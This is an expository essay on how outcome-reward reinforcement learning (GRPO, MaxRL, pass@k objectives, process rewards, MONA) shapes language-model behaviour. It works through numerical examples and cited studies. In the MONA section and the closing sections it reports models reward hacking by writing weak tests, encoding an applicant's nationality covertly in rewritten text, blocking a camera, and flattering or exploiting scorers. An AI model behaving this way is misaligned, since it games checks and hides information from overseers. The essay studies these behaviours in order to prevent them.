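A coach chooses a strategy by anticipating how an employer will judge the result. Developers also reward results when they train language models, but this reward directly changes the model that produced the result. In reinforcement learning from outcome rewards, a model attempts many tasks, a checker scores only the final results, and an algorithm makes behaviour that scored higher more likely.

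### From sampled attempts to a changed model

*What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) describes a loop that many reinforcement learning algorithms for reasoning share. The algorithm picks a prompt, such as a maths problem, and samples a group of complete attempts, called rollouts, from the current model. A checker gives each rollout a reward based on its result. The algorithm then gives each rollout a weight, called its advantage, which in simple versions is its reward minus the group's average. It adjusts the model's parameters to make rollouts with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely, then repeats the loop with the adjusted model.

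Suppose a model can choose Safe, which always earns 10, or Bold, which has a 30% chance of earning 50 and otherwise earns nothing. Its reward equals the result. If one Bold rollout succeeds in a group with four rollouts of each strategy, the average reward is 11.25. The success then has an advantage of 38.75, each failure −11.25 and each Safe rollout −1.25. Over many groups with four rollouts of each, the average advantage is +2.5 for Bold and −2.5 for Safe, so training makes Bold more likely.

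The standard objective is expected reward. If the model chooses Bold with probability q, its expected reward is 10 + 5q, which rises with q and doesn't depend on variance. The algorithm doesn't know these odds, so it estimates the direction of improvement from samples, using the identity

∇E[R] = E[R · ∇log π(y)].

Here R is the reward, π(y) is the model's probability of producing rollout y, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the model's parameters. Since ∇log π(y) equals ∇π(y)/π(y), a rare rollout causes a proportionally larger update when it occurs, which makes up for its rarity. Subtracting the average reward reduces noise without changing which strategy the updates favour on average.

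The objective is therefore risk-neutral, like linear pay with shared losses. But this describes the behaviour that training selects for, not the resulting model's goals, if it has any. If training offers only Safe and Bold, a model that calculates expected values earns the same reward as one that always picks the option with the largest possible gain. The two models would choose differently between Safe and Harmful.

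### Successes that the algorithm never samples

A strategy that succeeds once in 100 attempts produces no success in 92% of groups of eight rollouts (0.99⁸ ≈ 0.92) and in 53% of groups of 64. If all the rollouts in a group use this strategy and fail, they earn the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that group. If some of them use Safe, the failures have negative advantages and the model becomes less likely to try the strategy again.

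Suppose a success brings in 5,000, which gives the strategy an expected value of 50. One success makes up for 499 failures compared with Safe, and the average update favours the strategy. But the model generates its own training data, so after a run of failures it may almost stop trying the strategy before the first success, much like an agent whom the principal dismisses too early. A better formula can't help if the model never has a success to learn from. Davis and Recht make this point about problems for which neither the model nor the engineer can produce a correct answer.

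One remedy is to help the model find a success. Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning*, show the model its failed attempts and written criticism of them, then ask for a better answer. If every attempt in the group failed and a revised answer succeeds, the revised answer replaces one of the failures. In their experiments, methods that used only numerical rewards needed about 2.2 times as much training to reach the same performance. The criticism also describes what went wrong, which a pure outcome reward does not.

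### Dividing by the group's standard deviation

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm from 2024, divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This puts updates on a common scale but removes information about the size of a success. If one rollout in a group of G earns R and the others earn nothing, the success is R·(G − 1)/G above the average, and the standard deviation is R·√(G − 1)/G. The advantage is therefore √(G − 1), whatever R is. In a group of eight, a lone success has an advantage of 2.65 whether its reward is 50 or 5,000.

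This can reverse the ranking of Safe and Bold. The table shows the advantage of a Safe rollout in a group with four rollouts of each strategy.

| Successes among the four Bold rollouts | Probability | Safe's advantage before division | Standard deviation | Safe's advantage after division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.0% | +5 | 5 | +1 |
| 1 | 41.2% | −1.25 | 15.4 | −0.08 |
| 2 | 26.5% | −7.5 | 19.2 | −0.39 |
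| 3 | 7.6% | −13.75 | 20.6 | −0.67 |
| 4 | 0.8% | −20 | 20 | −1 |
| Average | | −2.5 | | +0.04 |

When every Bold rollout fails, the rewards are close together, so dividing by their standard deviation gives Safe a large advantage. The rewards are farther apart when some Bold rollouts succeed, so the division shrinks Bold's advantage. On average, the advantages after this division slightly favour Safe.

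The effect is stronger if the model rarely tries Bold. In a group with seven Safe rollouts and one Bold, the Bold rollout has an advantage of +2.65 if it succeeds and −2.65 if it fails, for an average of −1.06. Without the division, the average is +4.38. With the division, the average in effect depends on how often Bold beats Safe, but not by how much. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that in groups of two, the division always keeps only the sign of the difference between the rewards.

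Larger groups help if they contain enough attempts at Bold. With eight rollouts of each strategy, Safe's average advantage is −0.08, so training favours Bold again. As a group with a fixed mix of strategies grows, its standard deviation approaches a constant, and dividing by a constant doesn't change how the strategies rank.

The same division makes gambles with frequent small gains and rare large losses look better than they are. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and a model's reward is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. Predicting 99% gets a slightly higher reward than predicting 70% if the event happens, but a much lower one if it doesn't, and its average reward is lower (−1.39 compared with −0.61). Suppose also that a group has four rollouts of each prediction, all scored on the same outcome. After the division, the 99% prediction has an advantage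 of +1 when the event happens and −1 when it doesn't. Its average advantage is +0.4, so training favours the overconfident prediction.

Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, found this overconfidence in practice. In a simulation, a simple model predicted outcomes in 20 categories whose true rates ranged between 0 and 1. After training with GRPO, it gave the lowest available probability to categories with rates below a half and the highest to those above a half. They also trained a language model, Qwen3-4B, to predict whether disabling a gene would have a strong effect on a cell. The table gives the calibration error, roughly the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies.

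| Training method | Simulation | Gene experiments |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 |

When Bereket and Leskovec measured accuracy by whether each prediction fell on the right side of 50%, it was nearly the same, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have missed the problem.

Several other researchers have dropped the division. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, object that it gives extra weight to questions on which almost all attempts succeed or almost all fail. Their variant, Dr. GRPO, removes both the division and a separate adjustment for answer length. It kept wrong answers from growing longer and maintained reasoning performance, but because it made both changes at once, this result doesn't isolate the effect of the division. Huang and colleagues also train without the division, as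 does *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*. In one of that paper's comparisons, on survey questions, the division made little difference.

The division does help when successes are rare. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that without it, the advantage of a lone success is almost three times smaller in a group of eight and up to ten times smaller in groups of 64 to 128. A model trained without the division may therefore learn more slowly from its first success on a hard problem.

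### When a result can only pass or fail

In maths and programming, the reward is often 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Expected reward then equals the chance of passing, regardless of the size of the gain. As with a bonus for reaching a target, a low pass mark favours Safe, while a high one favours Bold and Harmful equally. Because only two payoffs are possible, as with lottery tickets, even a risk-averse objective would rank the strategies the same way.

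The GRPO reversal can't happen with these rewards. Davis and Recht show that the average update always raises the chance of passing, with or without the division. But the division changes how much weight each prompt gets. If p is the chance of passing a prompt, ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the average of p, while GRPO with very large groups maximises the average of 2·arcsin(√p). Under GRPO, a gain of one percentage point therefore counts about five times as much at a pass rate of 1% or 99% as at 50%. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) derives the same formula and concludes that the extra weight on very easy and very hard prompts is part of what GRPO optimises rather than a side effect.

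Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer either objective in general, since a flexible enough model would reach a 100% pass rate on every prompt under both. Until then, the weights can affect which problems the model learns to solve.

Small groups also make rare successes look less exceptional than they are. On a prompt with a 1% pass rate, any group of eight attempts that contains a success has an average pass rate of at least 12.5%. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) shows that dividing by the standard deviation rescales such errors but doesn't remove them.

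Pass-or-fail scoring also encourages guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, point out that if a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0, guessing is better whenever the guess has a chance of being right. In one example, they asked a language model for a person's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Of ten popular benchmarks they reviewed, nine used pass-or-fail grading and gave no credit for admitting uncertainty.

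They propose to subtract t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer and to state the threshold t in the question. An answer with probability p of being right then scores

p − (1 − p)·t/(1 − t)

on average, which is positive only if p is above t. With t at 0.9, the penalty is 9 points. An answer that is 80% likely to be right then scores −1 on average, so "I don't know" is better. With a penalty of 1, the same answer scores +0.6 and is worth giving. The penalty has the same purpose as charging an agent for losses, and its size decides which gambles are worthwhile. Kalai and colleagues prove which answers score best, but the proof doesn't measure how much of the guessing by real models is due to grading.

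### Fewer kinds of solution

Training on expected reward can also narrow the range of methods a model uses. Suppose approach A solves 60% of a set of problems, approach B solves the other 40%, and the model can't tell in advance which approach a problem needs. The model maximizes expected reward by always using A, but then it solves only 60% of the problems however many attempts it makes. If it picks A or B with equal probability on each attempt, a single attempt succeeds only 50% of the time, but at least one of eight attempts succeeds 99.6% of the time.

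In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on maths, programming and visual reasoning. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. The trained models did better with one or a few attempts, but the original models overtook them as k increased. With 128 attempts, for example, an original model with 32 billion parameters scored about 9% higher than its trained version on Minerva, a set of maths problems. The original models could also already produce the solutions that the trained models gave. Yue and colleagues concluded that training had made good solutions easier to sample but had narrowed the range of problems the models could solve.

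Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, reply that pass@k gives credit for lucky answers. They counted an attempt as successful only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct, using another language model to judge the reasoning. By this measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter model did better than the original for every k they tested, up to 1,024.

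Yue and colleagues had anticipated this objection and checked some of the reasoning by hand. For the hardest problems it solved in GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the original model had at least one correct solution with sound reasoning in 24 out of 25 cases, and the trained model in 23 out of 25. They also found the same crossover in programming, where guessing is very unlikely to produce code that passes every test. But Wen and colleagues cite another study in which training improved pass@k for values up to 1,024, with a persistent gain on programming problems. The hand checks covered few problems and the automated judge can make mistakes, so it is still unsettled whether training reduces the number of problems a model can solve by sound reasoning.

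*Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (Song, Kempe and Munos, 2025) gives more direct evidence that training reduces variety. It compares the number of different answers a model gave during training with the number in an equally large sample from the original model. The model in training solved problems faster at first but eventually solved fewer than the original. It also gave fewer different answers to problems it had never solved, even though a group of answers that all fail produces no update of its own. Song and colleagues infer that the loss of variety on solved problems spreads to unsolved ones.

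Outside help can counteract the loss. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a training method that finds problems at the limit of a model's ability, provides guidance from a teacher, and then applies reinforcement learning. The training raised success rates for both one attempt and 256 attempts in models from three families. This shows that a model can improve beyond its starting range, but the new ways of solving problems came partly from the teacher.

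### Objectives that give more weight to rare successes

A developer who wants variety can train on pass@k directly, by rewarding the model if at least one of k attempts succeeds. For one prompt, the objective is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, where p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. In the example with two approaches, the best policy for eight attempts uses A 51% of the time, but a single attempt then succeeds only 50% of the time.

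Another option is to maximise the average logarithm of p, which is maximum likelihood, the standard objective when a model learns from correct examples. Under this objective, raising a pass rate from 1% to 2% counts as much as raising it from 50% to 100%. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) connects this to pass@k through the series

log p = −[(1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + …].

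Each power (1 − p)ᵏ is the chance that k attempts all fail. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses only the first term. The paper's method, MaxRL, includes more terms as the number of rollouts grows. In practice, it divides each advantage by the group's average reward rather than by the standard deviation, as GRPO does. With MaxRL, a single success among eight rollouts has an advantage of 7, compared with 2.65 under GRPO and 0.875 without division.

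The table shows how much each objective values a small improvement in p at different pass rates.

| Objective | Weight | p = 1% | p = 50% | p = 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO, large groups | 1/√(p(1 − p)) | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| Pass@8 | 8·(1 − p)⁷ | 7.5 | 0.06 | about 0 |
| MaxRL, eight terms | (1 − (1 − p)⁸)/p | 7.7 | 2 | 1 |
| Maximum likelihood | 1/p | 100 | 2 | 1 |

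Pass@8 barely rewards making a fairly reliable method more reliable, while maximum likelihood still rewards it somewhat. In the two-approach example, maximum likelihood leads the model to use A 60% of the time, so a single attempt succeeds 52% of the time and at least one of eight attempts succeeds 99.3% of the time. GRPO with large groups gives extra weight to rare successes, but the model still learns to use A every time because GRPO gives equally large extra weight to making A completely reliable on the problems it already solves.

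*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* reports experiments that fit this account. In a maze task with a small model and a million training mazes, MaxRL with 16 rollouts per maze beat GRPO with 128. The paper also compares the two methods on language models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, each tested on four sets of maths problems. MaxRL matched or beat GRPO with one attempt, and in seven of the eight comparisons it improved pass@k over the original model. MaxRL needed up to about 20 times fewer samples than GRPO to find a correct solution, assuming a perfect checker. These results support MaxRL for problems with a right answer, but the method as presented doesn't handle graded rewards, so it can't account for Bold's success bringing in five times as much as Safe's.

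For graded rewards, the counterpart of pass@k is to reward the best of k results. With two attempts, the expected best result is 25.5 for Bold, 10.8 for Harmful and 10 for Safe. This objective makes sense if the attempts are drafts and the developer uses only the best one. If the model carries out every attempt in the real world, the objective leaves out some of the losses, as a floor under pay does, and rewards Harmful more than Safe.

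Risk-sensitive objectives raise a similar problem. A common form is

(1/η)·log E[exp(η·R)],

which for small η is about the expected reward plus η/2 times its variance. A negative η makes the objective risk-averse. At −0.1 it values Bold at 3.54, the same as the CARA agent who keeps the whole result, so training would favour Safe. A positive η encourages risk, but at 0.05 the values are 29.4 for Bold, 26.8 for Harmful and 10 for Safe. The larger the positive η, the more the objective rewards a high possible gain, even when the strategy loses money on average.

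Exploration bonuses instead reward a model for trying something unusual. Song and colleagues add a bonus of 1/√N for an answer the model has given N times to the same problem, so it falls from 1 the first time to 0.5 the fourth time and 0.1 the hundredth. The method is practical because even with many samples, the original models gave fewer than 50 different answers per problem on average.

The simple bonus helped models solve more training problems but didn't consistently improve their performance on new ones, perhaps because it encouraged them to return to answers already known to be wrong. Song and colleagues then subtracted a constant from the bonus so that it penalized answers the model had given often. With a constant of 0.5, the penalty starts after the fourth time. They switched the bonus off when every answer in a group was correct, so that it wouldn't discourage the model from repeating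 the right answer.

They also tested a method that penalises repeated answers within the same group. Both this penalty and the adjusted bonus beat GRPO on new problems by nearly every measure of success, from one attempt per problem to 32. After training, when the model no longer receives a bonus for trying something new, the penalty gave the better balance between accuracy and variety.

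## Outcome and process rewards compared in training

If every attempt in a group fails, an outcome reward gives the model nothing to learn from. A process reward scores the intermediate steps, so it can still favour a failed attempt that started well. Depending on how the developer scores the steps, it can also reward a sensible attempt at Bold that happens to fail, much as a fee for a sound method does.

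### How developers score steps

The most direct way to label steps is to ask people. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) showed annotators a problem, a reference solution and a model's solution, and asked them to mark the first major mistake, meaning a step that stated something incorrect or that the model would have to undo to reach the right answer. All the steps before it counted as correct and the rest as incorrect. An unusual step can earn full credit under this rule if the annotator can follow it. But the label doesn't reflect how promising the step was. A correct step that makes no progress scores the same as one that makes the problem much easier to solve, and a promising guess that turns out to be false counts as a mistake.

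Uesato and colleagues collected labels for only 1,560 solutions, but sampled 96 solutions to each problem from their models. Developers therefore train a second model to predict the labels, and use its predictions as rewards. This step scorer, or process reward model, may score an unusual step too high or too low because it learned only from the solutions that people labelled.

Another method estimates how much a step raises the chance of success, for example by having a model finish the solution many times from that point. *AutoPSV* (2024) describes a scorer that learns from final answers alone. AutoPSV compares the scorer's estimates of the chance of success before and after each step, and treats a large enough relative drop as the first error. This can penalise an unusual step just for being risky. If any positive result counts as a success, moving from Safe to Bold lowers the chance of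 success from 100% to 30%, even though Bold's successes bring in five times as much.

Rewarding each step by the change in the estimated expected result avoids this problem. Moving from Safe to Bold raises the expected result from 10 to 15, so the step earns +5 whether or not the attempt later succeeds. But if the model that finishes the attempts succeeds with Bold only one time in ten, the estimate falls to 5 and the step earns −5.

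An overseer can also approve each step based on how useful it looks for the rest of the task. This rewards Bold only if the overseer sees that it is promising.

Developers can mix process rewards with outcome rewards, or score only some of the steps. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) models the second option as a range from labeling every step to labeling only the outcome, with intermediate cases such as labeling every tenth step.

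### Early comparisons and the move to outcome rewards

Uesato and colleagues compared outcome and process rewards on the school maths problems in GSM8K, using a 70-billion-parameter language model. Their process-based models began by imitating human solutions step by step. Human raters checked the reasoning in 200 correctly answered problems per model. The table also includes an outcome scorer, which learned to rate solutions from final answers alone.

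| Training | How the final solution was chosen | Wrong answers | Flawed reasoning among correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | Outcome scorer | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Reinforcement learning on the outcome scorer's ratings | Outcome scorer | 13.8% | 5.5% |
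| Imitation, then reinforcement learning on a step scorer's ratings | Step scorer | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Training on final answers alone produced nearly as many correct answers as imitation, with much less labelling, but more of those answers rested on faulty reasoning. The outcome scorer's ratings agreed more closely with human judgements of the steps than with the final-answer labels it was trained on, which may explain why training on its ratings closed much of the gap. The figures for flawed reasoning are rough because raters often disagreed. For example, the 12.4% would be 2.1% if both raters had to find an error and 22.8% if one was enough.

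*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman et al., 2023) collected about 800,000 human labels on solution steps and found a clearer advantage for process supervision. Each scorer picked the best of 1,860 solutions to each of 500 harder maths problems. The step scorer picked a correct solution 78.2% of the time and the outcome scorer 72.4%, while a majority vote was right 69.6% of the time. The paper used the scorers only to choose between finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote them, so the result doesn't show how step rewards change what a model attempts.

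In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek shifted practice towards outcome rewards with its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. It trained an initial version, R1-Zero, with rules that checked the final answer and the format. R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. DeepSeek had also tried scoring individual steps, but found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether one was correct. It also found that models learn to exploit a trained scorer. These results show that outcome rewards can work very well, but DeepSeek published no controlled comparison with step rewards.

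Developers still use step checks outside training. For example, *Thinking Costs Tokens* (2026) cites Lightman and colleagues to support a checker that verifies intermediate arithmetic and where citations come from while a system answers financial questions.

### When outcomes are nearly as informative as steps

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, asked how much worse a learner does when a fixed set of recorded attempts gives only the total reward for each attempt instead of the reward for each step. Their learner estimates a reward for every step so that the estimates for each attempt add up as closely as possible to its recorded total. It can then use any method designed for step rewards.

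The learner's estimates for individual steps can be wrong even if the totals are right. If it overrates the first step by 0.3 and underrates the second by 0.3, the errors cancel, but they may not cancel in a new strategy that combines the steps differently. However, Jia and colleagues show that the totals reveal such errors at a point that many recorded attempts pass through. What happens after that point depends only on the current state, so the data contain many combinations of earlier and later steps. If the errors in either part varied much, some of the totals would be wrong.

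The guarantee depends on how well the data cover the new strategy. For each action in each state, compare how often the new strategy takes it with how often the recorded attempts do, and let C be the largest of these ratios. With n recorded attempts of H steps, the error in the new strategy's estimated reward is at most proportional to

√(H³ · C · log(|R|/δ) / n).

Here |R| is the number of reward functions the learner considers, and δ is the probability that the bound fails. Learning from step rewards also requires more data as C grows. Outcome data are therefore nearly as informative as step rewards, in that the extra data needed grow only as a power of the number of steps, not exponentially.

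For example, suppose a task has 20 steps with two options each. In the recorded attempts, options were chosen at random, and the new strategy always takes the first option. If the state includes only the number of the current step, C is 2. If it also includes every earlier choice, only about one recorded attempt in a million matches the new strategy at every step, and C is 2²⁰. The second case applies to language models when every token counts as a step, because the state is then the whole text so far. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that coverage of states and actions is then essentially the same as coverage of whole attempts, which removes most of the benefit of their result.

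Neither kind of data guarantees a good estimate for a strategy missing from the recorded attempts. For example, C is infinite if nobody has tried Bold.

Step labels may also save a lot of data even if the difference isn't exponential. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) gives a saving by a factor of about 6.7 for chains of 20 steps and 21.7 for chains of 100. Both figures equal the number of steps divided by its natural logarithm. The result from Jia and colleagues allows for differences of this size.

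### Why the advantage works as a step reward

Developers can estimate step rewards by having a reference model finish the attempt after each step. They can then reward each action by its Q-function or its advantage function. The Q-function is the expected total reward if the agent takes the action and the reference model finishes the attempt. The advantage function subtracts the expected total reward if the reference model instead takes over before the action is chosen, so it measures only the improvement from the action itself.

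Jia and colleagues prove that the advantage is a sound reward and give an example where the Q-function fails as one. A model first picks a north or a south route, which earns nothing, and then makes a good or a bad move. On the north route, the good move earns 1 and the bad move earns 0. On the south route, the good move earns 2/3 and the bad move earns 1/2. The reference model goes north and would make the bad move on either route.

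Going south has a Q-value of 1/2, and going north has a Q-value of 0 because the reference model will not make the good second move afterwards. The Q-value of the second move is its reward. The table compares the totals if the model makes the good second move.

| Route | True reward | Sum of Q-values | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| South | 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |

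A model that maximises the sum of Q-values goes south and loses a third of the available reward. The Q-function counts the future reward on the south route twice, once when the model chooses the route and again when it makes the second move. The advantage counts only the improvement at each step. For any strategy π and reference strategy μ, the expected sum of advantages is

J(π) − J(μ),

where J is the expected total reward. J(μ) doesn't depend on what the model does, so maximising this sum also maximises the expected reward. The model is in the position of an agent who has bought the whole result for a fixed fee of J(μ).

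This argument holds only if training adds up the advantages over the whole task. A model trained to maximize only the next reward would still go south, because the first step south earns 1/2 and the first step north earns nothing. It would miss the better plan because the reference model can't finish it.

Jia and colleagues also assume accurate estimates. Their example shows that rewarding Q-values can fail, but not how often. They note that the approach is nevertheless widely used in training language models.

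### Learning from outcomes while exploring

*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) studies models that learn from their own attempts instead of recorded ones, as models in training usually do. It measures how well a single, ideally chosen mix of experience could cover everything that any available strategy might do. If a mix with good coverage exists, the paper's algorithm can find a near-optimal strategy from outcomes alone, and the number of attempts it needs grows only as a power of the number of steps, H. It needs about H times as many attempts as a comparable method that uses step rewards.

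The algorithm explores by making optimistic estimates of untested strategies. It chooses estimates of rewards and future values that fit the results so far and make the best available strategy look as good as possible. Chen and colleagues show that it has to estimate both together. If it first settles on the step rewards that best fit the totals, it can get stuck repeating attempts that never reveal that those estimates are wrong.

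They also found problems with only two steps where step rewards are far more informative. The number of attempts a learner needs grows roughly with d² when it gets step rewards, where d is the number of unknown parameters in the reward, but exponentially with d when it gets only outcomes. With only outcomes, the problem is as hard as a known one in which the reward stays flat until the learner tries something close to the best action, so outcome rewards help little in finding a rare success.

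### Finding paths through a graph

In *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) trained a very small language model to find paths between points in a network. The main experiment used 100 points, with a 15% chance of a connection from one point to another. They made about a fifth of the pairs with a valid path available for training and kept the rest for testing. They also ran experiments on Blocksworld, a block-stacking puzzle.

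Wang and colleagues compared two learning methods. One was policy gradient, the basis of methods such as GRPO, with a reward based only on whether the whole path was valid. The model reached 100% accuracy on the training pairs, but its answers kept getting less varied until it gave only one path per pair. Accuracy on new pairs then began to decline. A penalty for moving too far from the original model preserved variety but limited training accuracy.

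Q-learning instead estimates the value of each move as its immediate reward plus the value of the best next move. Wang and colleagues used it with both kinds of reward. The outcome reward was 1 for reaching the target by a valid path. The process reward was 1 for reaching the target, minus 1 for every move between unconnected points.

With the outcome reward, accuracy fell to nearly zero on both training and test pairs. Only the last move could receive a reward, so the model ended up giving all earlier moves the same value, legal or not. With the process reward, the model did about as well as policy gradient on the training pairs and significantly better on the test pairs. It also kept its variety, because every legal move that left the target reachable ended up with the same high value.

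Step rewards therefore preserved unusual solutions here, partly because a simple rule could check each move without favouring familiar paths. Evaluators of research or business plans have no such rule. The comparison also does not show whether step rewards would have preserved variety under policy gradient training.

### A comparison in a small model

Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) write in *Reward Granularity in RLVR* that most recent work on automatically checked rewards still scores only the final answer. They trained a language model with half a billion parameters on GSM8K, using GRPO with five attempts per problem, and varied only the reward. The outcome reward was 1 for a correct answer. The process reward was the share of steps that matched a calculation in the reference solution, with a penalty if the model used more than 1.5 times as many steps as the reference.

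| Weight on steps | Weight on final answer | Correct answers, 1,319 problems | Valid reasoning, 45 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | – | 33.1% | 56% |
| 0% | 100% | 53.8% | 40% |
| 10% | 90% | 49.3% | – |
| 50% | 50% | 57.4% | – |
| 90% | 10% | 61.1% | 60% |
| 100% | 0% | 63.7% | 22% |

Training with the process reward alone produced the highest share of correct answers, 10 percentage points more than the outcome reward. When all five attempts fail, partial credit can still distinguish better attempts from worse ones, which may matter more for a weak model. But the process reward also drew on the whole reference solution, so the model had more information to learn from.

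Palandye and colleagues say in their abstract that process rewards led to more valid reasoning and more suitable lengths, but in their results table the model trained on process rewards alone had the least valid reasoning and strayed furthest from the reference length. The mixture with 90% of the weight on process rewards did best on both measures among the trained models in that table. These figures are imprecise because they come from only 45 problems, and the accuracies come without a range across repeated training runs.

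The study is weak evidence that process rewards would encourage Bold. A correct solution by an unusual method may contain few of the reference calculations and so receive little reward. A higher score on school maths can just mean that the model has improved at the standard method.

### MONA and the overseer's approval

An overseer can reward a method that no reference solution contains. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a training method that relies on this kind of approval. The name stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning reinforces an action for its immediate reward and for all the rewards that follow. MONA reinforces it only for

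immediate reward + overseer's approval.

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The model can therefore learn long plans, but only if each step looks useful to the overseer.

MONA is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, where a model takes several steps that together earn a high reward for something the developer doesn't want. In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. It was rewarded for writing correct tests, but not for making them thorough. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write tests so simple that a bad program could pass. The model trained with MONA earned a lower measured reward, but its programs did better on separate, high-quality tests.

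In another experiment, a model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality and then made decisions from the rewritten text. Farquhar and colleagues constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model encoded nationality in the tone of the rewritten text, describing the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one. With MONA, the model's score was close to the best possible without using nationality.

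Both methods used the same rewards in these two experiments. MONA prevented the exploits because a later reward couldn't reinforce the earlier step that set it up. The overseer didn't have to notice the hidden message. But MONA can't prevent exploits that take only one step, such as writing a program that contains the expected test answers, or flattering the overseer.

The approval also must not depend on what happens after the action, so an advantage can't be estimated in the usual way, by finishing the attempt and looking at the result. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the decisions of a frozen copy of a model, the loan summaries again revealed nationality. The results that could correct an overseer's low opinion of Bold can therefore also reward a hidden exploit.

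An overseer who knows Bold's odds would prefer it to Safe, and the model would keep that approval even if Bold failed. But if the overseer thinks Bold succeeds only one time in ten, training favours Safe, however often Bold actually succeeds. Ordinary reinforcement learning on outcomes could correct the overseer's mistake after enough attempts.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this drawback with a move that AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts first thought it was a blunder and later considered it brilliant. They write that MONA would make such a move difficult, if not impossible, to learn, because human players didn't foresee its value.

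An overseer can get help from a prediction market or a research team, whose members might know more about Bold. But traders who noticed the hidden nationality in a loan summary would predict a high reward, and the overseer might then approve the summary without knowing why they expected it to score well. Developers can also let the model consider a few future rewards. In a simple grid game where a model could block a camera to score twice, this helped when the approval was inaccurate, but it also made camera-blocking more likely. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because they thought developers could still detect and fix most exploits.

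### The cases for process and for outcomes

In *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of the AI research organisation Ought argued for supervising process because many important tasks, such as long-range forecasting, provide too little feedback for training on results. Their example was the James Webb Space Telescope, which people expected to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it, not because earlier copies had succeeded. They also warned that optimising strongly for a measured outcome rewards a system for gaming the measure, possibly in ways people don't understand.

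The same observation about understanding supports rewarding outcomes. If a developer rewards only steps that people understand, training gives the model little incentive to discover anything better. Rewarding results can reinforce a good strategy that nobody would have approved, and a final answer is often easier to check than each step. This argument is strongest in games such as Go, where the result is unambiguous and a failed experiment has no consequences outside the game. It is weaker if the checker misses part of the result, such as Harmful's losses.

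Process rewards avoid some exploits of the final measure but create others. Under the step reward used by Palandye and colleagues, a solution with three correct steps out of four earns 0.75. If the checker accepts repeated steps, adding two of them raises the reward to about 0.83, with no length penalty because a four-step reference solution allows up to six steps. The model trained on this reward alone did sometimes duplicate steps. When learned scorers or human overseers judge the steps, a model can instead gain reward by writing steps that seem better than they are.

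None of these experiments directly measured whether training makes a model willing to take risky strategies with a higher expected value. The maths studies gave every correct answer the same reward, and Wang and colleagues counted every valid path equally. Farquhar and colleagues looked for exploits but did not check whether the model declined good gambles. Researchers could test this directly by training copies of one model on choices such as Safe, Bold and Harmful, rewarding some copies for results and others according to an evaluator's estimates. They could make some of those estimates wrong, then offer each copy new gambles with stated odds to see whether it had learned to choose by expected value or to repeat what the evaluator approved.
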